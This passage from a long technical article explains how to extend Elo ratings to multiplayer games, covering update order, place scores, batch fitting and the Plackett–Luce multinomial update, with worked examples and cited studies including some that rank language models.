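Mixing the two questions makes ratings inaccurate. Suppose a site uses the normalised expected score but gives the winner 1 and everybody else 0. A would then need to win 28.8% of games at the lopsided table to keep a steady rating, but wins only 3%. Even if A's rating started out correct, at $K = 32$ it would fall by about 8 points per game, slightly faster than under averaging.

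Rating only the winner's pairs avoids this. At the lopsided table, A gains 40.7 points for winning, loses 1.0 when the 2100 player wins and 27.2 when a 1200 player wins. Weighted by the chances in the table, the gains and losses are both 1.2 points per game, so a correct rating does not change on average.

The balance holds at any table if the Plackett–Luce model is right. Let $\gamma_i$ be the strength $10^{R_i/400}$ and $\Gamma$ the sum of all the strengths. Player $i$ wins the game with probability $\gamma_i/\Gamma$ and gains $K(1 - E_{ij})$ from $j$. Player $j$ wins with probability $\gamma_j/\Gamma$ and takes $KE_{ij}$ from $i$. The average gain and the average loss are equal:

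$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j} = \frac{\gamma_j}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

The choice between all pairs and winner's pairs depends on what the rating should measure. A player who comes second in every four-player game against opponents rated 1500 beats two of the three each time, so with all pairs their rating settles at about 1620. With winner's pairs it keeps falling, because they never win a game.

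## How the order of updates changes the ratings

The method described so far computes each pair's expected score from the players' ratings before the game. Many programs instead update the ratings after each pair, and this sequential updating makes the final ratings depend on the order of the pairs. The order of the games also affects the ratings, and this effect is larger and remains even when a program avoids the problem within a game.

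### Order within a game

Suppose A wins at the even table, where all four players start at 1500, and a program with $K = 32$ rates A's wins over B, C and D in that order. The win over B moves A up 16 points to 1516 and B down to 1484. A's expected score against C is now 0.523, so A gains only 15.3 points and C drops to 1484.7. A's rating is then 1531.3, so the win over D adds 14.6 points and D drops to 1485.4. A finishes on 1545.8, instead of the 1548 that a simultaneous update gives.

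B, C and D had the same rating and the same result, but B lost 1.4 points more than D because of the order of the updates.

The JavaScript function *elo*, published on deno.land, has this flaw. It takes the ratings in finishing order and rates all six pairs of a four-player game in turn, overwriting both players' ratings each time. According to a comment in the code, four players rated 1200 end up at 1246, 1215, 1185 and 1154. A simultaneous update gives 1248, 1216, 1184 and 1152. The mistake is easy to miss because the function is correct for two players. jupegarnica (2021) posted the same code with the same output on GitHub. A programmer can fix it by keeping the starting ratings, computing every change from them and adding the changes at the end.

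At the lopsided table, the size of the error depends on when the program gets to the strongest opponent. These are the changes when A wins:

| Order of A's wins | A gains | 2100 player loses | 1200 players lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.7 | 31.0 | 4.8 and 4.8 |
| 2100 player first | 39.2 | 31.0 | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| 2100 player last | 40.5 | 31.0 | 4.8 and 4.7 |

Beating the 2100 player raises A's rating by 31 points. If that match is processed first, the system treats A as a stronger favourite in the other two, so A gains fewer points from them. If it is processed last, hardly any updates remain for the 31 points to affect.

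These differences are small compared with the noise in an Elo rating, and they shrink with the square of $K$. At the even table, the winner's shortfall is 2.2 points with $K = 32$ and 0.55 points with $K = 16$. Dividing $K = 32$ by $N-1$, as the duelling heuristic does, cuts the shortfall to a quarter of a point.

But the shortfall grows quickly with the number of players. If a battle royale has a hundred equally rated players and $K$ stays at 32 for every pair, a simultaneous update gives the winner 1584 points and a sequential one gives about 490. In the sequential update, the first loser on the list drops 16 points and the last drops fewer than 2. Neither update is sensible with $K$ that large. With $K$ divided by 99, the winner gains 16 points from the simultaneous update and 15.6 from the sequential one.

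Sequential updates predicted results slightly better in one test. The operator of the Terra Mystica site rated past games both ways and used the ratings to predict later ones. The sum of squared errors was 6437 with sequential updates and 6523 with simultaneous ones. The operator could not explain the improvement, and reducing $K$ did not reproduce it. Sequential updating may have helped because it makes smaller changes to the ratings of players who beat everybody or lose to everybody, and pairwise splitting over-counts those results most. A 1.3% difference on one site is weak evidence, and there are more direct ways to correct for over-counting.

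### Order across games

Even if all the changes from a game are applied together, the ratings still depend on the order in which the games are processed. Among players of similar strength, each new two-player game at $K = 32$ shrinks the contribution of all earlier games by about 4.6%, so a result counts for about half as much after 15 more games. In four-player games with all pairs rated and $K$ undivided, this happens after only about five games.

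Giving recent games more weight is useful when players improve, because their old results are less informative, but players can also exploit it. The Terra Mystica site's operator gives the example of a player with ten games about to finish who rushes the five they are losing and stalls the five they are winning.

Take a player rated 1500 who plays ten two-player games against opponents also rated 1500, with $K = 32$, and wins five. These are the final ratings:

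| Order of results | Final rating |
|---|---|
| Five wins, then five losses | 1484.8 |
| Loss and win in turn | 1503.1 |
| Five losses, then five wins | 1515.2 |

The last player's rating had fallen to 1427 by the time the wins began, so each win was a mild upset and earned more than 16 points. The results are the same in all three rows, but the ratings differ by up to 30 points. Larger multiplayer steps would increase the gain from stalling.

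### Rating several games together

A site can extend the simultaneous update from one game to many. *Achieving the Highest Possible Elo Rating* notes that chess organisations often add up a player's gains and losses over a whole tournament and change the rating once at the end. Glicko, the predecessor of Glicko-2, likewise groups matches into rating periods and updates once per period, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes.

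If the ten games above fell into one period, the player would end on 1500 in every case. But order still matters between periods, so a player could stall a game until the next period begins. Ratings also go out of date during a period. A player who improves quickly keeps facing opponents matched to their old rating, and each win earns points as if the earlier wins in that period had not happened.

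### A smaller K

With $K = 8$, losing five games and then winning five leaves the player only about 1 point ahead, so stalling is hardly worth the trouble. But the rating also adjusts more slowly. It needs about 87 games to close two-thirds of the distance to its true value, according to Szczecinski's formula, compared with 22 at $K = 32$.

Ratings stay noisy for any $K$ above zero. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that they settle into a random spread, which narrows to the true values only as $K$ goes to zero. In Szczecinski's simulations of 30 players, the standard deviation of a settled rating rose from 42 points with $K$ averaging 20 to 76 points with $K = 60$.

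By Szczecinski's rule of thumb, two ratings at $K = 32$ must differ by about 75 points before one can be 84% sure that the higher-rated player is better. Noise in the ratings also exaggerates differences in skill, so predictions are too confident. In the $K = 60$ simulation, he got the best predictions by raising the 400 in the Elo formula to about 580. At $K = 20$, a similar correction did not meaningfully improve the predictions.

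Like FIDE, many organisations compromise by using a larger $K$ for newcomers. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested such schedules on 4.6 million two-player games of Ludo. One used $K = 60$ for a player's first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 after that. Others halved these values, raised them or held $K$ at 30 throughout. The choice made almost no difference to how well the ratings predicted winners: F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, ranged from 0.548 to 0.554.

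That doesn't mean $K$ is unimportant, because Ludo involves a lot of luck and these players had started only recently. And an F1 score depends only on which player the model favours, so it would not show that a large $K$ had made the predictions overconfident.

### Averaging over shuffled histories

If players' skills don't change, the order of their games carries no information. One can then shuffle the record, run Elo through it from the start, repeat this many times and average the final ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes doing this with 1,000 shuffles to rank AI chat models from people's votes between two answers, because the ratings had varied too much under ordinary Elo.

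In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 results between two models and reordered them repeatedly to find how many shuffles are needed for the average ratings to settle. When one model won 55% of the time or less, a single ordering often failed to separate the two clearly, and a larger $K$ made this worse. The averages settled after about 100 shuffles.

Averaging over shuffles removes the noise, but ratings still adjust slowly when $K$ is small. In another simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, while A and C never met. With $K = 1$, the average over 100 shuffles put C about 19 points above B. Losses to A had lowered B's rating, and C's rating, which depended on its games with B, had not yet fallen to match. With $K = 16$, the average put B ahead by about 8 points.

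The order of updates can matter even in a large record. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, built a leaderboard of nine language models based on the jokes they wrote, and ran Elo at $K = 32$ through ten shuffles of 10,800 comparisons. The standard deviation of a model's final rating across shuffles was about 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at most. Averaging each model's rating over the ten shuffles should reduce the typical standard deviation to about 9 points.

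Ajayi and Mitra consider the effect small because the ratings on the leaderboard span more than 200 points. It is small compared with the gap between the top and bottom models, but neighbouring models can be much closer. With one of their two AI judges, a batch fit put Claude 3.5 Haiku above Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 points, but the averaged Elo put it below by 6 points.

Shuffling can also destroy a useful order. In the programming contest Halite, bots played free-for-all games of two to six players. The final round had 95,562 games among 1,592 bots, and the bots did not change during the round. Haskin, in *A Quick Rating System Comparison*, trained several systems on 90% of the games and measured how often they wrongly predicted which of two bots would finish ahead in the rest. Microsoft's TrueSkill, which also updates game by game, had an error of 44.7% with the games in their original order,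 47.7% on average with them shuffled and 48.6% with them reversed.

The contest had begun with mixed games and moved towards evenly matched ones as the ratings settled. In the original order, the games that drew the finest distinctions therefore came last, when the ratings were accurate enough to benefit from them. Haskin tested each shuffle separately and did not average their ratings, so the result shows that a single shuffled history can be a poor substitute for the real one, but not that averaging fails.

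Another option is to average each player's rating over time instead of over shuffles. Olesker-Taylor proves that, after an initial settling period, this average comes close to the true rating with high probability. This method needs no stored games, but it also assumes that skill stays constant.

### Fitting the whole record at once

The Terra Mystica site processes its full record of games three times, with $K$ at 16, then 4, then 1.77. Each pass starts from the ratings the previous one produced, so later results affect how early games are rated. On the operator's test, this reduced the squared error from 6687 to 6612. The order of the games still matters, but less than in a single pass.

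A batch fit removes order completely. It looks for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded results together as probable as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per game, and a sum is the same in any order. The slope for each player is again proportional to $S - E$, now added up over all their games. At the best fit every slope is zero, so

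$$\sum_{\text{games}} S = \sum_{\text{games}} E$$

for every player. Each player has won exactly as many games as the ratings predict. For the player who won five of ten games against opponents fixed at 1500, the answer is 1500, whichever games finished last.

A computer can find the ratings by repeating a simple step. Let $W_i$ be player $i$'s number of wins, $n_{ij}$ the number of games between $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma_i$ the strength $10^{R_i/400}$. Each round replaces every strength with

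$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

until the values stop changing. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, use this method to rank language models across ten games.

The fit gives no finite rating to a player who has never lost. After the single game at the even table, for example, A has won every pair, and no finite rating predicts a perfect score. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids this with a regularised fit, which penalises extreme ratings. It rates language models at 18 competitive social games, many of them with more than two players, and splits each game into pairs of opponents. A batch fit of pairs still over-counts the evidence, so the ratings look more certain than they are. Fitting whole finishing orders with the Plackett–Luce model avoids that.

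Batch fitting needs the full history, and every new game can change the ratings of players who were not in it. Haskin's first batch fit of the Halite games, which used Plackett–Luce, took three hours, and adding one game took another 16 minutes. A newer algorithm cut these times to 13 seconds and 7 seconds. The batch fit had the lowest error of the systems Haskin tried, at 43.9%.

The larger drawback of a batch fit is that it assumes skill never changes. Suppose a player wins 25 of 100 games against opponents rated 1500, improves, and then wins 75 of the next 100. A batch fit of all 200 games gives a rating of 1500. The player's current level is about 1691, and an ordinary Elo rating with $K = 32$ would by then be close to that.

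The assumption is often reasonable for AI models. LMSYS replaced its shuffled Elo with a batch fit, reasoning that most models are static and that it had every past vote. The rankings hardly changed, but the confidence intervals became more accurate. The old ones had been too wide because they included the noise of Elo itself. LMSYS also had to separate two versions of GPT-4 that it had been rating as one player, and their ratings were 1201 and 1152.

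Plomecka and colleagues make the same distinction between AI models and people. They fit their ratings in batches because a fixed version of a model doesn't learn between games, and they treat a model as a new competitor when the software around it changes. Sites for human players, such as Lichess and Board Game Arena, use ratings that follow changing skill. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) supports that choice. Most of the real game records it examines violate the assumption that skill is fixed, and Elo often predicts their results better than more complex systems do.

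## What score each finishing place should earn

A rating program needs an actual score $S$ for each player. In chess, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In a four-player game, the designer must decide what second, third and fourth place are worth, and this decision affects both the ratings and how people play to improve them.

### Between linear scores and winner-takes-all

Pairwise splitting gives one point per opponent beaten, so every step up the finishing order is worth the same. Dividing by the number of pairs produces the linear scores that Dehpanah and colleagues use. At the other extreme, the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. The *elo-multiplayer* package on Lib.rs also offers an exponential score that covers the range between them. For a player who finishes in place $v$ among $N$, with a base $\alpha$ greater than 1, it is

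$$S(v) = \frac{\alpha^{N-v} - 1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\alpha^{N-i} - 1\right)}$$

As $\alpha$ falls towards 1 the scores become linear, and as it grows the winner's share approaches 1. These are the scores for four players:

| Place | Linear | Exponential, $\alpha = 2$ | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.636 | 1 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0 |
| Third | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

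Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How should we score athletes and candidates*, give a reason to choose from this family. Suppose one athlete wins every race of a season and the organisers later disqualify her. The order of the others within each race is unchanged, so their overall ranking should stay the same. Under the scores used in biathlon, it can change. In one event of the 2013/14 World Cup, removing Gabriela Soukalová, who won both races, would have lifted Franziska Hildebrand above Nadezhda Skardino. Kondratev and colleagues prove that the ranking survives the removal of an always-first or an always-last athlete only if the gaps between neighbouring places grow or shrink by a constant factor. The exponential scores have this property, with $\alpha$ as the factor.

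A season's points total ignores the strength of the opposition, however. An Elo update also needs an expected score, and it has to be the average of the same place scores:

$$E_i = \sum_{v=1}^{N} P_i(v)\,S(v)$$

where $P_i(v)$ is player $i$'s chance of finishing in place $v$. With linear scores, the pairwise expected scores are enough, because they add up to the number of opponents a player should beat. With winner-takes-all, only the chance of winning matters. With anything in between, one needs the chance of every place.

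The Lib.rs package skips this step and compares its exponential scores with the pairwise expected score, which can't exceed 0.5 in a four-player game. First place scores 0.636, so with $K = 32$ every win adds at least 13 points, however high the winner's rating is. At the lopsided table, if finishing orders follow the Plackett–Luce model, the 2100 player's rating rises by an average of about 12 points per game and A's falls by about 5, even though both ratings were correct at the start.

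The multiplayer function in Stephenson and Sonas's *PlayerRatings*, described in R Documentation's *elom*, lets users set the score for each place. If the scores don't sum to zero, the ratings as a whole can drift up or down.

### Tied or uncompared losers

If a game records only the winner, it is unclear what to record between two losers when the game is split into pairs. Rating only the winner's pairs leaves the losers uncompared. A programmer who wants a result for every pair might instead score two losers as a draw, with 0.5 each, as in chess.

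The choice makes no difference at the even table, because a draw between equals moves neither rating. At the lopsided table, suppose the 2100 player wins, with $K = 32$ and no scaling. If the losers are not compared with each other, A loses 1.0 point. If they count as tied, A also draws with two players rated 1200, against whom A's expected score was 0.85. Each draw lowers A's rating by 11.2 points, so A loses 23.3 in total, while each 1200 player gains 11.0 points despite losing.

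Under the tie coding, every loser has one loss and two draws, so A loses 23.3 points whichever opponent wins. A's rating starts out correct but falls by about 21 points per game on average. If these four people played only one another, A's rating would settle about 11 points above the 1200 players' ratings, although the true gap is 300. The better coding leaves the losers uncompared, because a missing comparison is not evidence that two players performed equally.

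Players can tie even in contests that rank everyone. In the 2026 version of the Topcoder rating system, Batty argues that a tie in a programming contest usually means the problems failed to separate the players. The most accurate of the several treatments he tried added half a place to both the actual and the expected rank for each tied opponent. Because the tie adds equally to both ranks, this is close to leaving the pair out. TrueSkill instead includes the probability of a tie in its model.

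### When second place means something

Giving separate scores to the places below first makes sense when those places reflect the same skill as winning, or when the game itself rewards them. In a race, the runner-up is usually the second-fastest competitor. Many poker tournaments pay prizes for several places, so players try to reach them.

In Catan, the player who finishes second in points may not have been the second most likely to win. Rewarding lower places also encourages deals. A player in last place who can't win can offer to throw the game to someone else in return for help in reaching third. With all pairs rated at $K = 32$ and four equally rated players, moving from fourth to third is worth 32 points, as much as moving from second to first. Under the Lib.rs rule with $\alpha = 2$, moving from fourth to third is worth 8.7 points and moving from second to first is worth 34.9. Scoring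 only the win removes this incentive because all losing places earn the same.

Rating only the winner's pairs creates a different incentive problem, because a player who can no longer win protects their rating by helping the highest-rated opponent win. At the lopsided table, A loses 1.0 point if the 2100 player wins but 27.2 points if a 1200 player does.

People do respond to such incentives. *Paired comparisons for games of chance*, a 2023 paper that presents a rating system for the online card game Duelyst II, reports that raising the displayed number becomes a main objective for many players. Racers also respond to place scores. In 1999 Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc motorcycle championship by 227 points to 226 without winning a race, while the runner-up, Marco Melandri, won five. Kondratev and colleagues don't blame Alzamora for avoiding risks, but they point out that spectators want riders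 to fight for first. Bernie Ecclestone, who ran Formula One, proposed ranking drivers by number of wins and using lower places only to break ties. In Kondratev and colleagues' family of scoring rules, only this one prevents a winless driver from becoming champion when someone else has won a race, but it also lets one driver secure the title with half the season left.

The same trade-off appears in ratings. The player who always comes second against three opponents rated 1500 settles at about 1620 with linear scores, but would settle at about 1532 with exponential scores and $\alpha = 2$. Both figures use the pairwise expected score.

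### Wins in an imaginary knockout

Some systems derive the score for each place from a model of the contest. Powell treats a finishing order as a series of eliminations that remove one player at a time until only the winner is left. Under this model, moving up from place $v+1$ to place $v$ among equal players earns $K/v$ points, so each step up is worth more than the one before. He argues that a good finish is better evidence of skill than a bad finish is of weakness, because a strong driver can easily finish last after an early engine failure, while a weak driver rarely outlasts the whole field.

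Powell compared this version with its mirror image, which fills the places from first to last and has steps that shrink towards the top. Over 873 Formula One races from 1970 to 2021, the elimination version gave the winner a higher probability than the mirror image did in 76.3% of races. He set the same $K$ for both by a rule of thumb instead of tuning each, so part of the gap could come from that $K$ suiting one version better.

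Batty arrives at similar scores by asking how many matches a player would have to win in a knockout tournament to reach a given place. Among $2^k$ players, the winner wins $k$ matches and the runner-up one fewer. Extending this to every place $r$ among $n$ players gives a score of

$$\log_2 n - \log_2 r$$

In a field of eight, first place is worth 3 wins, second 2, fourth 1 and last 0. Halving a player's place always adds one win, whether the player moves from second to first or from 2000th to 1000th.

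Batty scores the player's expected rank $\hat{r}$ with the same formula, and $n$ cancels out of the difference:

$$\Delta R = K(\log_2 \hat{r} - \log_2 r)$$

The best fixed $K$ on Topcoder's record was 65. That value suits contests with hundreds of entrants, but the even table still shows the shape of the scores:

| Place | Linear, all pairs, $K = 32$ | Powell's eliminations, $K = 32$ | Batty, $K = 65$ |
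|---|---|---|---|
| First | +48 | +34.7 | +85.9 |
| Second | +16 | +2.7 | +20.9 |
| Third | −16 | −13.3 | −17.1 |
| Fourth | −48 | −24.0 | −44.1 |

Batty's changes add 45.7 points to the pool, or about 11 per player per game, because the logarithm of the expected rank, 2.5, is 1.32, while the logarithms of the four places average only 1.15. In a very large field of equals, the surplus approaches 29 points per player. Batty argues that some inflation is justified because contestants improve with practice, but he acknowledges that rankings alone can't show how much they improve. A later variant of his system raises newcomers' starting rating by about 51 points a year to keep pace.

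His scores also pass only half of the test that Kondratev and colleagues set. Adding a player who is certain to finish last doesn't change anyone else's update, but adding an unbeatable player does. A player who beats the other three at the even table gains 85.9 points, but only 52.5 for beating the same three while finishing behind an unbeatable fifth.

For the main comparison, Batty divided a $K$ of 247 by the square root of the number of rounds a player had entered, so $K$ falls to about 49 by the 25th round. He also damped extreme results. This version predicted the ranks better than Topcoder's old ratings in 86.5% of 2,182 rounds. Its average error was 0.752 wins, compared with 0.827 for the old ratings. The simpler formula with a fixed $K$ of 65 had an error of 0.776, which is about two-thirds of the improvement.

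Batty chose the settings on the same rounds that he used for the comparison. This favours his system, though a handful of settings can't overfit some 818,000 results by much. For anyone rating board games, the size of the field matters more than this bias. The tuned version won 97.9% of the comparisons in the 243 rounds with 800 or more players, but only 54.8% in the 167 rounds with 2 to 16 players, which is not clearly better than chance.

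### From a place to a performance

The score for a place can also reflect how well athletes who finish there perform on average. Kondratev and colleagues show how to calculate such scores when times are available. In the men's 100 metres of the 2015 Diamond League, winners finished 0.28 seconds behind the world record on average, runners-up 0.38 and eighth-placed sprinters 0.63. Rescaling the averages for the eight places gives scores of 100, 73, 59, 49, 42, 27, 11 and 0. If performances are independent draws from one distribution, adding up these scores ranks athletes by their expected overall performance.

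Most games have no direct measure of performance, such as a time, and the opposition changes from one contest to the next. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, infer a player's performance from their finishing place and their opponents' ratings. Their system, Elo-MMR, assumes that each player performs at a hidden level near their skill and that players finish in order of these levels. In a contest with thousands of entrants, a player's place then determines their level quite precisely. It is roughly the level at which their expected rank would equal their actual rank.

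Let $F_j(p)$ be the chance that player $j$ performs below the level $p$. If all ratings are equally certain, a player $i$ who beat $b$ opponents without a tie has the performance $p$ that solves

$$b + 1 = \sum_{j \neq i} F_j(p) + 2F_i(p)$$

The terms with $F_i$ come from the player's own earlier rating, which counts as one extra tie. In this version of Elo-MMR, a tie counts as a win plus a loss. Without the $F_i$ terms, a player who beat everybody would have an infinite performance. In a large field, these terms have little effect.

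Four players are far too few for Ebtekar and Liu's approximation, but the two tables show how the equation takes account of the opposition. If levels vary according to the Elo curve, A's performances are:

| A's place | Even table | Lopsided table |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1741 | 1889 |
| Second | 1570 | 1562 |
| Third | 1430 | 1347 |
| Fourth | 1259 | 1125 |

Winning counts for much more at the lopsided table because A has to beat the 2100 player. Finishing behind a 1200 player also counts against A more there. First place among a thousand players all rated 1500 would be a performance of 2700, and tenth place about 2300.

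The new rating is a weighted average of the player's past performances, in which older performances and those far from the average count for less, so one freak result has a limited effect. Ebtekar and Liu tuned each system on the first tenth of the record and tested it on the rest. On Topcoder's contests, Elo-MMR predicted 73.1% of pairs correctly, against 72.3% for Topcoder's own system. On contests from Codeforces, another programming site, it predicted 78.6% correctly, against 78.3% for the site's own system.

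### Losing on purpose

These gains in accuracy are small, and Elo-MMR's more unusual feature is a guarantee about incentives. Topcoder's old system and Glicko-2 track each player's volatility, a measure of how erratic their results are, and make larger rating changes for volatile players, whose ratings are probably poor estimates. But a player can exploit this by alternating very good and very bad results until their volatility is high, then playing honestly. The enlarged gains exceed the points lost on purpose. According to Ebtekar and Liu, players discovered this trick in both Topcoder's contests and the video game Pokémon Go.

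Elo-MMR also allows larger changes for inconsistent players, but Ebtekar and Liu prove that players can't benefit from losing on purpose. If a player had finished higher in any past contest, and everything else had stayed the same, their rating today would be higher. Elo with all pairs rated and an undivided $K$ can lack this property in a hundred-player game. The update can overshoot so far that, for the same finish, a player who starts with a slightly higher rating ends with a lower one, so an earlier loss would have helped them.

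The proof assumes that the other players' ratings, their order relative to one another and the set of contests everyone entered stay fixed. It therefore doesn't cover collusion, and a rule that always rewards a higher place makes the bargain for third place in Catan worthwhile. It also doesn't cover the choice of when to play. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (2026) describes this problem in American college sport, where rankings based on wins and losses can lead teams to avoid risky opponents.

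## Modelling the winner directly with the Plackett–Luce model

The extensions so far adapt the two-player formula to games with more players. A more direct approach is to apply the gradient argument behind Elo's update to the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player's probability of winning the whole game. The resulting update is only slightly longer than Elo's.

### One chance for each player

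Under the model, player $i$ wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{10^{R_i/400}}{\sum_j 10^{R_j/400}}$$

where the sum runs over everyone at the table, including $i$. With two players this is the Bradley–Terry model. With four equal players it gives each of them 0.25.

At the lopsided table, the player rated 2100 has a strength of 177,828, A has 5,623 and the 1200 players have 1,000 each. These add up to 185,451, so A's chance of winning is 5,623 out of 185,451, or 3.0%. The 2100 player wins 95.9% of the time and each 1200 player 0.5%.

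Many formulas give equal players equal chances. The reason for using this one is a principle that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which David Hunter sets out in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (2004). For any group of players at the table, a member's chance of winning the whole game should equal the chance that somebody in the group wins, multiplied by the member's chance of winning a game among the group alone. For A and the two 1200 players, the chance that one of the three wins is 4.1%, and A would win 73.8% of games among them, so A's chance of winning the whole game is 3.0%, as before. Luce proved that if every player has some chance of beating every other, winning chances that follow this principle must have the form above.

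The principle implies that the odds between two competitors do not depend on who else takes part, as *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) explains for rankings of algorithms. At the lopsided table, A is 5.6 times as likely to win as a 1200 player, and in two-player games A would also beat that player 5.6 times for every loss. Real games can violate this, for instance when several players gang up on the leader or when an identical copy of one player joins the table.

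The same formula can also be derived by assuming that each player performs at a random level around their rating and that the highest level wins. Weng and Lin show that two-player games follow the Bradley–Terry model if the levels have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Powell cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, among distributions that shift with a player's strength but keep the same shape, only the Gumbel gives Plackett–Luce probabilities for games with more than two players. With ordinary bell curves, the chance of winning a four-player game has no comparably simple formula.

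### The multinomial update

Suppose player $w$ wins. Writing $\alpha = \ln(10)/400$ as before, the logarithm of the probability of this result is

$$\ell = \ln p_w = \alpha R_w - \ln \sum_j e^{\alpha R_j}$$

The first term contains only the winner's rating, and its slope is $\alpha$. The second term contains everybody's, and its slope in $R_i$ is $-\alpha p_i$. Adding them gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dR_w} = \alpha(1 - p_w), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dR_i} = -\alpha p_i \quad \text{for each loser } i$$

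Taking one step along this gradient after each game, as ordinary Elo does, and letting $K$ absorb the constants produces the multinomial Elo update:

$$\Delta R_w = K(1 - p_w), \qquad \Delta R_i = -K p_i$$

The update is still $K(S - E)$, where the actual score $S$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else, and the expected score $E$ is the player's chance of winning the game.

The losers together lose $K$ times the sum of their chances, or $K(1 - p_w)$, which is what the winner gains. No rating can change by more than $K$. With two players, $p_i$ is the usual expected score and the update is ordinary Elo. The program computes all the chances from the ratings before the game, so it doesn't have to choose an order for pairwise updates.

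At the even table with $K = 32$, the winner gains 24 points and each loser drops 8, as with averaging. The lopsided table looks quite different:

| Player's rating | Strength | Chance of winning | Change for a win | Change for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 177,828 | 0.959 | +1.3 | −30.7 |
| 1500 (A) | 5,623 | 0.030 | +31.0 | −1.0 |
| 1200 | 1,000 | 0.005 | +31.8 | −0.2 |
| 1200 | 1,000 | 0.005 | +31.8 | −0.2 |

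A gains 31 points for a rare win and loses 1 point for an expected defeat.

These are A's changes under three updates that use nothing but the winner's name:

| Update ($K = 32$) | A wins | 2100 player wins | A 1200 player wins | A's average change per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged opponents | +24.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −7.0 |
| Winner's pairs | +40.7 | −1.0 | −27.2 | 0 |
| Multinomial | +31.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

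The last column assumes that the ratings are correct and the Plackett–Luce model holds.

With the multinomial update, A loses 1.0 point whichever opponent wins. That may look wrong, since losing to a weak player seems worse than losing to a strong one. But A did not lose a private match to the 1200 player. Given that A failed to win, the chance that the winner was some other player $j$ is

$$\frac{\gamma_j}{\Gamma - \gamma_A}$$

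where $\gamma$ is a player's strength and $\Gamma$ the total for the table. Taking A's strength out of the total leaves only the other players' strengths, so the winner's identity carries no further evidence about A. It does carry evidence about the others. If a 1200 player wins, that player climbs to 1232 and the favourite falls from 2100 to 2069. The system then predicts that A beats the winner 82% of the time in a two-player game, down from 85%.

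The equal losses also remove the incentive, which winner's pairs create, to help the highest-rated opponent win.

At the even table, the winner's-pairs changes of +48 and −16 are double the multinomial changes. With $N$ equally rated players the ratio is $N/2$, so a site could make the two methods agree at even tables by shrinking $K$ for winner's pairs, but they would still disagree at uneven tables.

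### Where the 2/N factor agrees

Narula's averaging formula multiplies the two-player expected score by $2/N$. When one player faces three opponents with the same rating, the average equals each opponent's rating, so averaging introduces no error. Any difference from the Plackett–Luce chance of winning then comes from the factor $2/N$.

| Player's lead over the opponents | Plackett–Luce chance | Narula's expected score |
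|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| −200 | 0.095 | 0.120 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| +200 | 0.513 | 0.380 |
| +400 | 0.769 | 0.455 |
| +800 | 0.971 | 0.495 |

The two columns agree only when the lead is zero. For small leads in a four-player game, Narula's expected score rises two-thirds as fast as the Plackett–Luce chance of winning.

Unequal opponents don't rescue the factor. Let $a_i$ be the ordinary average of the opponents' strengths and $g_i$ the strength that corresponds to their average rating. Setting the two expected scores equal and rearranging gives

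$$(N-2)\,\gamma_i = 2(N-1)\,a_i - N g_i$$

The average strength is never below the strength of the average rating, so $a_i \geq g_i$, and the right-hand side is at least $(N-2)a_i$. With three or more players, the formulas can therefore agree only for a player at least as strong as their average opponent. They may agree for one strong player at a particular table. But the weakest player meets the condition only if all the ratings are equal, so the formulas match for the whole table only in that case.

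The Plackett–Luce win probability can also approach 1, so the rating of a player who wins 60% of four-player games against three equally rated opponents settles about 261 points above theirs.

### How fast the ratings learn

With more players at the table, each player wins less often, so ratings converge more slowly. When a player's rating is slightly wrong in a game of $N$ equally strong players, the average correction per game is proportional to $K(N-1)/N^2$. By Szczecinski's approximation, covering two-thirds of the distance to the true rating at $K = 32$ takes about 29 games with four players and about 550 with a hundred, compared with 22 for two-player Elo.

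However, the standard deviation of a settled rating stays near 53 points at any table size. Each change is a true gradient step, so its random part shrinks along with the average correction. This does not hold when pairs are over-counted. A four-player site that wants its ratings to move as fast as two-player Elo can raise $K$ to about 43, which increases the standard deviation to about 61.

No reasonable $K$ can make winner-only results work well for a hundred-player battle royale. To recover the 22 games, $K$ would have to be about 800, and the ratings would then fluctuate with a standard deviation of roughly 265 points. Knowing who won gives almost no information about the other 99 players, so a site that runs games this large needs the finishing order.

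### Finishing orders by repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model extends to a whole finishing order by repeating the choice among the players who are still without a place. If the players finish in the order $1, 2, \dots, N$, the probability is

$$P = \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_N}\cdot\frac{\gamma_2}{\gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_N}\cdots\frac{\gamma_{N-1}}{\gamma_{N-1} + \gamma_N}$$

The most likely finish at the lopsided table is the 2100 player first, A second and the 1200 players behind them. The probability of this finish, with the 1200 players in one particular order, is 0.959 × 0.738 × 0.5 = 0.354.

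Hunter proves that, under this model, the chance that a group of players finishes in a given order relative to one another doesn't depend on who else is playing or how many. A club can therefore rate its three-, four- and six-player games together without any adjustment.

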